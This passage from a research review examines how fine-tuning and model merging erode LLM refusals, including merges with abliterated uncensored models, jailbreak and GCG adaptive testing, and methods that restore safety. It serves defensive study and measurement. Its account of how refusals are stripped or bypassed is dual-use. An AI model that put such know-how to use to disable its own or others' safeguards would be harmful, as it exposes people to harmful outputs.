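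This result may not contradict the finding that one direction controls refusal, because the overlap measure could easily miss such a direction. Suppose two updates each have 100 main directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and they share exactly one. Their expected overlap is about 0.058, compared with 0.049 for two random sets, so differences in the other 99 directions would hide the shared one. The measure is good at detecting a large region devoted to safety, and the experiments are fair evidence that no such region exists. They provide little evidence about whether there is a single direction with a strong effect.

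### Why both sets of results can be right

Ponkshe and colleagues see no conflict between their findings and the work on refusal directions. In their view, that work shows that changes along certain directions in a particular model strongly affect refusal. It does not show that those directions hold all of the model's safety, affect nothing else, or stay the same after more training.

The experiments also ask for different things. Switching refusal off requires one direction that affects refusal strongly and skill weakly. Filtering harm out of a fine-tune requires every harmful change to lie in directions that the skill doesn't use. A model with only two directions, u and v, can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Let

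safety = u − v and skill = v

and start the aligned model at u = 1 and v = 0. Setting u to 0 takes away all the safety and leaves the skill unchanged, as in the Qwen test. Learning the skill means raising v from 0 to 1, which also takes away all the safety. Filtering changes along u out of this fine-tune would achieve nothing, because it made none. Safety has a direction of its own here, yet v is pleiotropic.

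Raising u to 2 would restore safety without weakening the skill, compensating for the damage as the sugar gene did in mildew-resistant wheat. A separate refusal direction could therefore be useful in a merge even if the skill's own changes can't be made harmless, provided that strengthening it doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that strengthening it too much would do so.

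The two groups also built their subspaces from different weight differences. The Qwen test used an aligned model minus a copy without refusals, and those two models differ in little except refusing. Ponkshe and colleagues used an aligned model minus its raw base, and those two models also differ in following instructions, holding a conversation and doing arithmetic. Their results are strong evidence against methods that use the second difference to locate safety in the weights. None of these studies applied the first difference to Ponkshe and colleagues' contaminated updates, which would be the most direct comparison.

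### Removing conflicts during training

Several teams have since protected safety while a model learns a skill, without relying on a fixed difference between two older models. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied gradients, which set how each training step changes the weights. The gradients for safety lay in a small subspace, while those for useful tasks covered a much larger one. The two kinds of gradient often pointed partly in opposite directions, so a step that improved the skill also weakened safety. Their method, SPF, removes the conflicting part of each step. They report that it preserved performance on the new task and nearly all of the original safety, even when the training data were deliberately harmful.

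In the two-weight example from the theory of interference, the safety gradient at the base was (−0.6, 1) and the skill vector was (1, 0). Removing the part of the skill vector that conflicts with safety leaves about (0.74, 0.44). This new vector has no first-order effect on safety, but it covers only 74% of the distance along the weight that produces the skill. Further training can make up the difference if the second weight also rises to offset the effect on safety. If a real model recovers its full skill in this way, the skill did not need the harmful part of the original update, and the loss of safety was linkage drag.

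The example also helps explain why the alignment directions failed as a filter. A change can be orthogonal to an earlier alignment update without being orthogonal to the safety gradient. *SafeGrad* (2025) likewise removes conflicts between gradients. It finds that defences that train on safety and the task together work much less well when a large share of the data is harmful, and attributes this to these conflicts.

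### Leaving the response to harmful prompts unchanged

Another approach restricts which inputs an update can affect. A matrix's null space is the set of inputs it turns into zero. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with synthetic data that safety training slightly changes the feed-forward weights so that unsafe inputs fall into the weights' null space. This separates unsafe inputs from safe ones inside the network.

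Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, use the null space to protect an aligned model from later training. Their method, GuardSpace, records the activations X that harmful prompts produce at each layer. It then trains a LoRA adapter BA through a projection P, chosen so that PX = 0. For those prompts, the layer's output after training is

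(W + BAP)X = WX

where W holds the layer's original weights. If no layer responds differently to a harmful prompt, the next layer receives the same input as before, and the whole network keeps its original response. For other prompts, the adapter can still learn. This is weight disentanglement by design, at least for the harmful prompts that the researchers sampled.

The method was tested by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K data mixed with different shares of harmful examples. Before training, the model scored 13.8% on GSM8K and a moderation program flagged 2.4% of its answers to harmful prompts.

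| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary LoRA, GSM8K | Ordinary LoRA, harmful answers | GuardSpace, GSM8K | GuardSpace, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 23.8% | 56.0% | 28.0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 60.0% | 24.4% | 2.4% |

With 20% harmful data, GuardSpace kept 98% of the skill gain and recovered all of the lost safety, which is full separation on these tests. Ponkshe and colleagues used the same share of harmful data, and one of their models was also an aligned Llama-2 7B, but their filter could not separate safety from skill. One important difference is that the two projections act on different sides of the matrix. Theirs selects changes by the direction in which they alter a layer's output, while GuardSpace selects them by the inputs they respond to. Mathematics problems and harmful requests are easy to tell apart as inputs, even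 though they may need similar outputs from a layer.

Removing GuardSpace's projection raised the rate of harmful answers in the 10% experiment from 3.6% to 52.0%. GuardSpace also starts its adapter from the parts of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts, but removing that step raised the rate only to 5.2%. The method needs enough harmful prompts, since the rate was 24.8% with 120 of them but 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

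The result suggests that the safety loss in mathematics was linkage drag, because the model learned the skill without the changes that had damaged its safety. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic, and the inputs for all three tasks look nothing like harmful requests. Separation would be harder for a model specialized in chemistry or cybersecurity, because ordinary questions in those fields may produce activations similar to those of harmful ones. If they do, the projection would block some of what the model needs to learn.

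Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) may expose another weakness. Jain and colleagues found that jailbreaks produce activations closer to those of safe inputs. A projection based on plain harmful prompts may therefore not stop an adapter from changing how the model responds to a jailbreak. The moderation scores in the table come from a static test, so they cannot show whether this happens.

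*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the idea in reverse, adding safety to a capable model while keeping the changes in the null space of activations from general tasks. This would suit a developer who wants to make a good specialist model safe and has data for the safety training.

### Does it help to change the coordinates?

When a study reports that a certain share of weights matters for safety, it treats each weight as a separate unit. A safety-relevant pattern may instead be spread thinly over thousands of weights, each of which also belongs to other patterns. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, therefore describe the same weights in different coordinates. For each layer, they find the main directions U in its activations on harmful prompts with safe refusals,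 and rewrite the weight matrix as

W̃ = WU

Multiplying W̃ by Uᵀ recovers W exactly, so the model is unchanged. Each number in W̃ describes how the layer responds to one pattern in its input. WSR-Tune freezes the 10% of these numbers that matter most for safety and trains the rest.

After further fine-tuning, a Llama-2 model that the team had trained for safety gave harmful responses 53.8% of the time, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights cut the rate to 34.0%, and freezing 50% cut it to 18.4%. Freezing just 10% in the new coordinates, which are combinations of the ordinary weights, worked better than either, cutting the rate to 14.7%.

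The advantage was smaller in the published Llama-2-7B-Chat model:

| Fine-tuning on GSM8K | GSM8K | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Important weights frozen, ordinary coordinates | 40.4% | 9.2% |
| Important weights frozen, new coordinates | 39.0% | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing which weights to freeze. Changing the coordinates then lowered the harmful response rate by another 2.3 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which is closer to a trade-off than to separation. In the 13-billion-parameter version, WSR-Tune reduced the harmful response rate from 10.0% to 1.4% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and raised GSM8K accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%.

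Freezing ordinary weights helped much more here than in Wei and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the training data differed. Alpaca's general instructions directly teach a model to comply, whereas GSM8K teaches it to solve word problems. If this explanation is right, how easily safety can be separated from a skill depends on the skill as well as the model.

Kim and colleagues also measured how selective their protection was, using 256 safety examples and 256 mathematics problems that had not been used to choose the weights. In ordinary coordinates, the protected part covered 32% of the energy of the safety activations and 29% of the energy of the mathematics activations, a ratio of 1.12. In the new coordinates, it covered 53% and 36%, a ratio of 1.48. A perfect division would cover all of the safety energy and none of the mathematics energy. The change makes the region shared by safety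 and the task easier to divide, but the researchers caution that it does not completely separate the two.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares other methods with AsFT, which keeps each training step in line with the direction of a safety subspace. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AsFT reduced the harmful response rate to 5.3%, but its GSM8K score was only 19.7%, about half that of ordinary fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues would predict this, since they argue that limiting changes to alignment directions limits learning in general. However, the comparison is not a clean test of their argument, because AsFT trained a LoRA adapter while ordinary fine-tuning changed all the weights. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' experiments, where both used adapters, AsFT did not reduce accuracy, though 14.4% of its answers were harmful when 10% of the training data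 was harmful.

Fine-tuning may also leave more of the original safety in place than a specialist's behaviour suggests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* compared the shape of the loss on harmful content around different models' weights and found that fine-tuning preserves it. The paper concludes that training moves safety to less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it. If so, a specialist may need only a modest correction to refuse harmful requests again, and that correction need not undo the changes that produced the skill.

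The success of constrained training is only indirect evidence about merging, though. When a constraint rules out one set of weight changes, training can still find another that produces the same skill. Someone merging a finished specialist model has only the changes it already contains. Some of those may both support the skill and weaken refusals, even though a different training run could have avoided them.

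## What happens to safety when models are merged with no safeguard?

People who merge models usually combine models already fine-tuned for particular tasks and keep whichever merge performs best on the target skill. Nothing in this process protects the models' refusals of harmful requests. The effect on safety depends mostly on which models are merged. Some merged models show no loss of safety on simple tests, while others answer more harmful requests than any of the models they were made from.

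### One unsafe parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of safety in merged models in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024). They paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics specialist, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist. The two chat models refused most harmful requests, while the specialists answered many of them. The team merged each pair using TIES, TIES after DARE, and SLERP.

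Safety was scored on each model's answers to 1,733 unsafe prompts from a collection called BeaverTails. Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify content, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

The merge coefficients were chosen in two ways, both of which ignored safety. A grid search tested every combination of settings and kept the merge with the highest accuracy on the skill. EvoMM, an evolutionary search, tried a batch of random settings, drew new ones close to the best, and repeated. It scored each merge by how well that merge reproduced questions and answers the specialists had generated.

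The table gives the results for TIES. The last row for each pair shows the team's remedy, which adds safety data to the search.

| Model | Harmful response rate | Accuracy on the skill | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (aligned parent) | 8.5% | 49.6% | 0 | 1 |
| MAmmoTH (specialist) | 35.2% | 53.1% | 1 | 0 |
| Merge, grid search | 27.3% | 53.7% | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| Merge, EvoMM with skill data | 38.4% | 52.0% | 0.69 | −0.12 |
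| Merge, EvoMM with skill and safety data | 21.9% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 (aligned parent) | 2.1% | 68.9% | 0 | 1 |
| OpenBioLLM (specialist) | 51.7% | 71.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Merge, grid search | 10.7% | 74.1% | 1.79 | 0.83 |
| Merge, EvoMM with skill data | 20.2% | 73.2% | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| Merge, EvoMM with skill and safety data | 4.0% | 73.6% | 1.62 | 0.96 |

Most of the merges beat their specialist parent on the task skills. The parents are only about three points apart on those skills, so the exact fractions of skill kept mean little. Safety varied far more than skill. The grid-search merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH recovered less than a third of the safety that MAmmoTH lacked, and the EvoMM merge was less safe than MAmmoTH.

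Merging three models harmed safety more. On their own, Mistral, MAmmoTH and the mathematics specialist WizardMath had harmful response rates of 8%, 35% and 20%. The EvoMM merges of all three, chosen for skill alone, had rates of 51% and 52%.

Hammoud and colleagues found the same problem outside the laboratory, in a merge of seven Mistral-based models that people had downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3,000 times. The merge's harmful response rate was 47%, while its parents' rates ranged from 7% to 38%, with a mean of about 22%. Dilution alone should have left the merge's rate between those of its parents, so interference among the seven task vectors probably caused some of the safety loss.

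*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges chat models back towards the raw models they came from. As the raw model's share grew, the merges' scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the raw model's level. The paper argues that such a merge must be at least as safe as the raw model, which anyone can already download. That may well be true of the merges it tested, but merging does not guarantee it, since the seven-parent merge was less safe than any of its parents.

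The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong as a general rule. OpenBioLLM was much less safe than MAmmoTH, yet its grid-search merge recovered 83% of the safety gap. The grid search selected merges by skill alone, so it may have missed a safer merge that was almost as accurate.

### Treating safety as another skill

The team's remedy is to put safety into the score that the search maximises. An uncensored model writes unsafe questions, and every parent answers them. Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals, and the team keeps one at random for each question, discarding questions that no parent refused. EvoMM then looks for the coefficients that maximise

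fit to the refusals + α × fit to the skill answers

Here "fit" measures the probability the merged model gives to the stored answers. The method only changes which merge is selected, without training the models further or protecting any particular weights. A run takes about 45 minutes on four data-centre GPUs.

For Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, this gave full separation by a 5% margin on a static test, although the merge's harmful response rate was about twice the aligned parent's. For Mistral and MAmmoTH, it recovered only half of the gap, and there may be no coefficients that give both traits.

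The team set the balance α to 0.3. With α = 1, the Llama merge's harmful response rate rose from 4% to 11%, and accuracy did not improve. With α = 0, when the search used only refusals, accuracy stayed competitive. Longer searches did show a trade-off. Doubling the number of steps to 200 lowered the harmful response rate to 2.7% but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

Part of the remedy's advantage came from a weak comparison. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the synthetic skill questions with real ones, the harmful response rate from the search that ignored safety fell from 20% to 10%. Adding safety data then lowered the rate by 6.5 points, compared with 16 points with synthetic questions. Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals and graded the finished models, so any mistakes it makes could favour the method. The team also did not test whether the models refused harmless requests.

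### A grid of 120 merges

Hammoud's team studied specialists that were already unsafe. *When Skills Meet Safety*, published in August 2026, compares a harmless skill with a deliberately unsafe one. The researchers took three aligned chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and added to each either a mathematics adapter they had trained on worked problems or the changes from a public abliterated model. They used four methods (task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES, and TIES after DARE) and five merge coefficients, producing 120 merges.

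Someone could realistically merge with an abliterated model by accident. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people published 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 547 merges connected with removing safety. A tool that reduced the work to a single command helped raise the number of new originals from about 89 a month to 338. The merge count is probably too low, because the search relied heavily on keywords and would miss many merges whose makers did not mention an uncensored parent.

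Every merged model in the grid responded to the same 400 HarmBench prompts. A response counted as harmful only if both HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3 labeled it harmful. The next table shows the harmful response rate averaged over the four methods.

| Model and added skill | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
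| Qwen, uncensored | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama, uncensored | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

On Qwen and Llama, adding the mathematics skill did not raise the harmful response rate at any coefficient, while adding the uncensored model raised it steadily, to 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama. On Mistral, which answered almost half of the prompts before merging, mathematics raised the rate as much as the uncensored model did, and most of the increase had occurred by a coefficient of 0.4.

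The researchers conclude that a strongly aligned model tolerates a harmless merge and a weakly aligned one does not. Only one of these three models was weakly aligned, so the pattern needs more cases, and a further test already weakens it. When they merged a mathematics adapter into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had answered only 8% of the prompts, the rate rose to 14%. That is 24 more prompts out of 400, which is more than sampling error alone would explain.

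The effect also depends on the kind of skill. The smaller Qwen model's rate was 20% before merging. At a coefficient of 0.6, it was about 10% with mathematics, 24% with programming and 28% with Alpaca's general instructions. Alpaca weakened refusals most, as would be expected from data that directly trains compliance.

A parent model's label is also an unreliable guide to how harmful it is. Six public Qwen models advertised as uncensored or abliterated had harmful response rates from 21% to 68%. The least harmful barely differed from the ordinary chat model, while a later version from the same author was the most harmful. Merging that later version at 0.6 produced a harmful response rate of 62%.

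### How much the merging method matters

For any given base, skill and coefficient, the four methods' harmful response rates never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points. The researchers infer that the damage comes from the task vector and not from the algorithm. The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result, because the aligned model is the base and there is only one task vector to add. Linear averaging is then the same as task arithmetic, so the differences of up to 2.6 points between those two methods must come from rounding or from details of how the software ran. TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve, and DARE keeps the expected size of every change. The result is good evidence that switching to a different standard method won't make a merge with one unsafe specialist safe, but it provides little evidence about merges of several fine-tunes.

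The merging method can matter a good deal when the starting model is raw. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) merged five specialist models, one each for mathematics, programming, instruction-following, other languages and safety. Merges that started from a raw 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept between 57% and 81% of the specialists' performance, depending on the method. Merges that started from the chat version of the same model kept between 92% and 99%. Safety was scored mostly as the share of harmful prompts refused. The figures average all five abilities, so they do not show how much of the variation was in safety. But they are consistent with the 120-merge grid, in which the starting model also had a large effect.

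Merged models with a good average score can also lose more in some areas than in others. In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied seven standard merging methods to three of the same sets of specialists. The merged models scored an average of 12 points below the best specialist in each area, and the gap varied substantially between areas.

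### Why mathematics seemed to make models safer

The researchers inspected the answers and found that most of the apparent safety gain from adding mathematics was a scoring artefact. The measured harmful response rate had fallen by half on Qwen and by more than half on Llama.

Of the 50 prompts in the random subset the researchers examined most closely, 13 asked for copyrighted text. HarmBench normally counts an answer to such a prompt as harmful only if long stretches match the original work. The researchers had instead used their two classifiers, which can flag an answer for going along with the request even if its text is nothing like the original. Across Qwen's answers to these 13 prompts before and after the mathematics merges, the classifiers flagged 21%, while HarmBench's official check flagged none.

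The unmerged models' rates therefore included answers that broke no copyright, and the mathematics merges gave fewer such answers. Because this affects a quarter of the prompts, it could shift the total by many points even if the model handles requests for weapons or fraud as before. Merging in mathematics probably left these two models' refusals roughly unchanged.

A merged model that no longer works can also look safe without refusing anything, because classifiers flag harmful content, and broken sentences or off-topic answers contain none. Keyword scoring makes the opposite error by counting every answer without a phrase such as "I cannot" as harmful, including nonsense.

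*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which keyword matching counted 96% of cases as harmful, while a language model following written scoring instructions counted 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only restated the request in English, without refusing or helping.

Skill scores help to catch such failures. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, the Qwen merge with the uncensored model scored 80% on GSM8K, the same as unmerged Qwen, so its higher harmful response rate came from a model that still worked. But the paper reports no GSM8K scores for the mathematics merges, so its grid shows how those merges affected safety but not how much mathematical skill they gained.

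### Static and adaptive tests of the same merges

The table shows the harmful response rate under static tests and an adaptive test, GCG, before merging and after merging at a coefficient of 0.6. Both kinds of test used the random subset of 50 prompts.

| Model | Unmerged, static | Unmerged, adaptive | Mathematics, static | Mathematics, adaptive | Uncensored, static | Uncensored, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
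| Qwen | 24% | 48% | 10% | 28% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama | 20% | 22% | 6% | 12% | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral | 50% | 50% | 64% | 54% | 58% | 68% |

On fixed prompts, the mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe. Under adaptive testing, Qwen's rate of unsafe responses nearly tripled, but Llama's stayed low. Across the unmerged model and three mathematics merges, the adaptive rate exceeded the fixed-prompt rate by an average of 20 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. The copyright prompts partly masked this effect, and excluding them widened the gap for Qwen's mathematics merges from 17 points to 25.

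Each figure is rough because it comes from only 50 prompts, and the 28% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%. But a longer run of the same test also gave a higher figure for Qwen (40%) than for Llama (12%). A different adaptive test showed a wider gap, with 66–76% for Qwen's mathematics merges and 22–24% for Llama's.

The results mostly don't support the researchers' suspicion that merging wears away a deeper layer of safety while leaving simple refusals intact. The next table compares models on that different adaptive test before and after a mathematics merge at 0.6.

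| Model | Unmerged, static | Unmerged, adaptive | Merged, static | Merged, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen 14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma 9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Gemma had the lowest static rate of all the models tested, but the adaptive test succeeded against it on most prompts even before merging. Three of the four models were no weaker after merging. Qwen 14B may be an exception, but its increase was eight prompts out of 50, which could be chance, and its rate under GCG fell from 20% to 10%. On this evidence, the merged models mainly inherited a weakness from their aligned parent.

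Adaptive tests can also miss weaknesses. GCG succeeded on 0% of the prompts with unmerged Gemma, compared with 64% for the other test, but GCG was the more successful of the two on Phi-4-mini. For the Mistral mathematics merge, the adaptive rate of 54% is lower than the static rate of 64%. An adversary could use the plain prompts instead, and so succeed at least 64% of the time. An adaptive result is a minimum for what an adversary can achieve, and Llama may still be weak against a test nobody has tried on it.

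### What a static score can establish

If the scoring is sound, a high static rate is strong evidence of a problem, because it means people can get harmful answers with plain requests. Static tests are also better at detecting the safety lost by merging in an uncensored model. Merging one into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen raised the static rate on the 50 prompts from 24% to 52%, but the adaptive rate only from 48% to 54%. A determined tester could already get harmful answers from unmerged Qwen about half the time, and after the merge plain requests worked about as often.

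A low static rate is much weaker evidence, even without an adversary. Most tests collect one answer per prompt, but chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single refusal does not show that a model will refuse again. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance of at least one in 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave a Llama-2 chat model 50 unaltered harmful requests. With one answer per request, their language-model judge found nothing harmful. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of those may be errors, since a judge that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about half the time.

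Small differences in safety between merges may also be due to chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the harmful response rate ranged from 73% to 82% across the five runs. If one merge scores five points better than another on safety, the difference may come from the seed used in fine-tuning, and repeating the safety test on the same finished model would not reveal this.

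The method used to judge answers is another source of error. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Vicuna plain harmful requests, three scoring methods put its rate of harmful answers at 30%, 24% and 4%. *When Skills Meet Safety* checked its two-classifier rule against hand labels for 100 answers and found 84% agreement. Llama Guard 3 matched the hand labels much less often than HarmBench's classifier did, and it flagged far more answers. Hammoud's team relied only on Llama Guard 3's predecessor, so their comparisons between models are probably more trustworthy than their absolute rates.

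Even comparisons between models fail if the judge errs more on one than on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, against human labels on 6,642 answers from several models and kinds of test. When the researchers balanced the sample between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the model and the test. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had flagged. Plain refusals are easier to recognise, so judge errors should affect static scores less than adaptive ones.

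Measuring how much safety a merged model has retained requires comparing it with its aligned parent on the same tests, with the same judge and the same number of answers per prompt. If the merged model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts at a clearly higher rate than the parent, and the scoring is reliable, it has lost safety. If the rates match, it has kept its refusals on those prompts, but only adaptive tests of both models can show whether it has become easier to break.

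## How much safety returns when an aligned parent is merged back in?

When a model fine-tuned for a task starts to answer harmful requests, its developer usually still has the chat model it came from and can merge the two. The developer doesn't need to know which weights hold the safety behavior or the task skill, and the simplest version requires no safety data either. Some teams have averaged whole models, while others have added back only the weight changes that safety training seems to have made.

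### Averaging a specialist with its parent

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used the simplest formula:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_specialist

With λ = 0.5, this merge is one round of backcrossing. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on four tasks: reasoning, replies to patients, programming and calling software tools. For each merge, they tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value that did best on held-out task examples, without considering safety. They then used the WildGuard classifier to judge the models' answers to two collections of plain harmful requests.

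On HEx-PHI, one of these collections, fine-tuning raised the harmful response rate by more than three points in six of the twelve cases, which are shown in the table. Cells with three figures list the aligned parent, the specialist and the merge, in that order.

| Model and task | Task score | Harmful response rate | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3%, 67.8%, 69.2% | 1.2%, 12.4%, 6.4% | 1.21 | 0.54 |
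| Llama, medical | 0.524, 0.571, 0.574 | 1.2%, 38.9%, 4.1% | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Llama, programming | 71.6%, 74.2%, 75.3% | 1.2%, 11.7%, 4.3% | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| Gemma, programming | 52.0%, 52.6%, 53.0% | 0.0%, 5.8%, 3.0% | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2%, 65.9%, 67.0% | 9.1%, 17.9%, 12.3% | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, medical | 0.527, 0.575, 0.572 | 9.1%, 12.4%, 11.1% | 0.94 | 0.39 |

Merging the aligned parent back in restored some safety every time, but never all of it. The best case was the medical Llama model, whose harmful response rate fell from 38.9% to 4.1%, still more than three times its parent's rate. On AdvBench, the other collection, the three Llama merges in the table recovered between 68% and 99% of the lost safety. Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so all of these results come from fixed sets of prompts.

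Fine-tuning had also made the Llama specialists, especially the reasoning and medical ones, worse at following instructions on IFEval. Merging brought their scores back close to the chat model's. This fits Gilestro's finding that merging with an ancestor does less damage than merging with a contemporary.

### Does averaging only undo the fine-tune?

Averaging a specialist with its parent only scales the specialist's task vector by λ, so a merge at λ = 0.6 undoes 40% of every change that fine-tuning made, useful or harmful. Perhaps the merged model is safer only because it is less specialized, and the developer could have achieved the same result by fine-tuning less.

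Merging an aligned parent back in does undo part of the fine-tune, but the skill scores don't support the conclusion that safety returns only as skill is lost. If safety and skill traded off one for one, the last two columns of the table would add up to 1, but they add up to between 1.3 and 2.2. In nine of the twelve cases, the merged model scored higher on the task than the specialist did, so undoing part of the fine-tune usually improved the skill.

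A likely explanation is that fine-tuning had gone on too long. Farn and colleagues found that their models did better early in training than after the planned three passes through the data, so they mostly used the version from step 500. Some of the skills may also have been easy to keep. Qwen gained 42 points on reasoning from about 4,000 examples, and a gain that large and quick may come mostly from learning the expected answer format, which may require much less than the full task vector.

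The team did not compare the merge with a specialist whose training was stopped even earlier. If that specialist were as skilled and as safe as the merge, averaging would be a convenient substitute for stopping in time. The team did try weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training. On Llama's reasoning task, these left the skill unchanged but raised the harmful response rate from 12% to 31% and 36%. So restraining training does not in general restore safety, though a shorter run still might.

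Their medical Llama results also show how strongly safety depends on λ. The SLERP merge scored 0.579 on the task and answered 24% of harmful requests, compared with 0.574 and 4% for the plain average. SLERP and plain averaging hardly differ for models this close together, so the selection step probably picked a λ nearer the specialist for SLERP. If so, that choice added only about a tenth of the fine-tuning gain in skill while making harmful answers six times as frequent. The added skill matters even less because the score only measures how closely a reply resembles a real doctor's.

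### Adding back only the safety

Another approach leaves the specialist's changes alone and adds a correction. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, called theirs RESTA. They first made a harmful copy of the aligned parent by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The difference between the two is the safety vector, which they added to the specialist:

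θ_merged = θ_specialist + γ (θ_aligned − θ_harmful)

They did not subtract the raw base model, which avoids the difficulty that Ponkshe and colleagues later ran into.

RESTA assumes that the specialist's task vector equals a useful part minus some multiple of the safety vector. If so, adding the right amount of the safety vector cancels the harm and leaves the skill untouched. In breeding terms, the method assumes linkage, though it could also work under pleiotropy if the added vector compensates for the damage.

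The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics, programming and general instructions in three languages, and used γ = 0.5 throughout. The aligned parent scored 22.7% on GSM8K and 11.6% on the programming test HumanEval. GPT-4 judged 2.2% of its answers harmful on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that the team wrote.

| Fine-tune | Task score before and after RESTA | Harmful response rate before and after | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
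|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all weights | 31.4%, 31.8% | 12.9%, 1.8% | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 26.4%, 26.4% | 31.1%, 10.5% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Programming, all weights | 18.3%, 17.7% | 27.0%, 3.9% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Programming, LoRA | 15.9%, 14.6% | 46.4%, 20.9% | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The first row shows full separation on a static test. The programming losses are only one or two of HumanEval's 164 problems, so they may be noise. CatQA is a slightly unfair test because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from it. But on a separate set of harmful questions, RESTA cut the fully fine-tuned mathematics model's rate of unsafe answers from 5.6% to 1.0%, below the parent's 1.5%.

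The correction worked less well in other languages. For the fully fine-tuned Chinese and English instruction models, it recovered about 79% of the lost safety on the English questions and 61% on a Vietnamese translation of them.

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) computes a harm vector, θ_harmful − θ_aligned, keeps only the largest 10% of its entries and subtracts a multiple of the result from the specialist's weights. Subtracting a harm vector is the same as adding a safety vector, so the weight change differs from RESTA's mainly in the trimming. A second stage shifts the model's activations towards safe answers while it runs. The table lists the two stages separately because the second isn't merging.

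| Specialist | Harmful response rate alone | After the weight change | After both stages | Task score before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaMath | 56.7% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 25.6%, 24.7% |
| WizardMath | 79.6% | 51.4% | 37.7% | 82.0%, 81.0% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% | 62.1% | 51.5% | 29%, 27% |

LlamaMath, a fine-tune from the RESTA team, returned to the safety level of Llama-2's chat model, which gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the same AdvBench prompts. The other two specialists stayed far less safe. Hazra and colleagues also found that all three specialists refused fewer harmless prompts after both stages than before, so the extra safety did not come from indiscriminate refusing.

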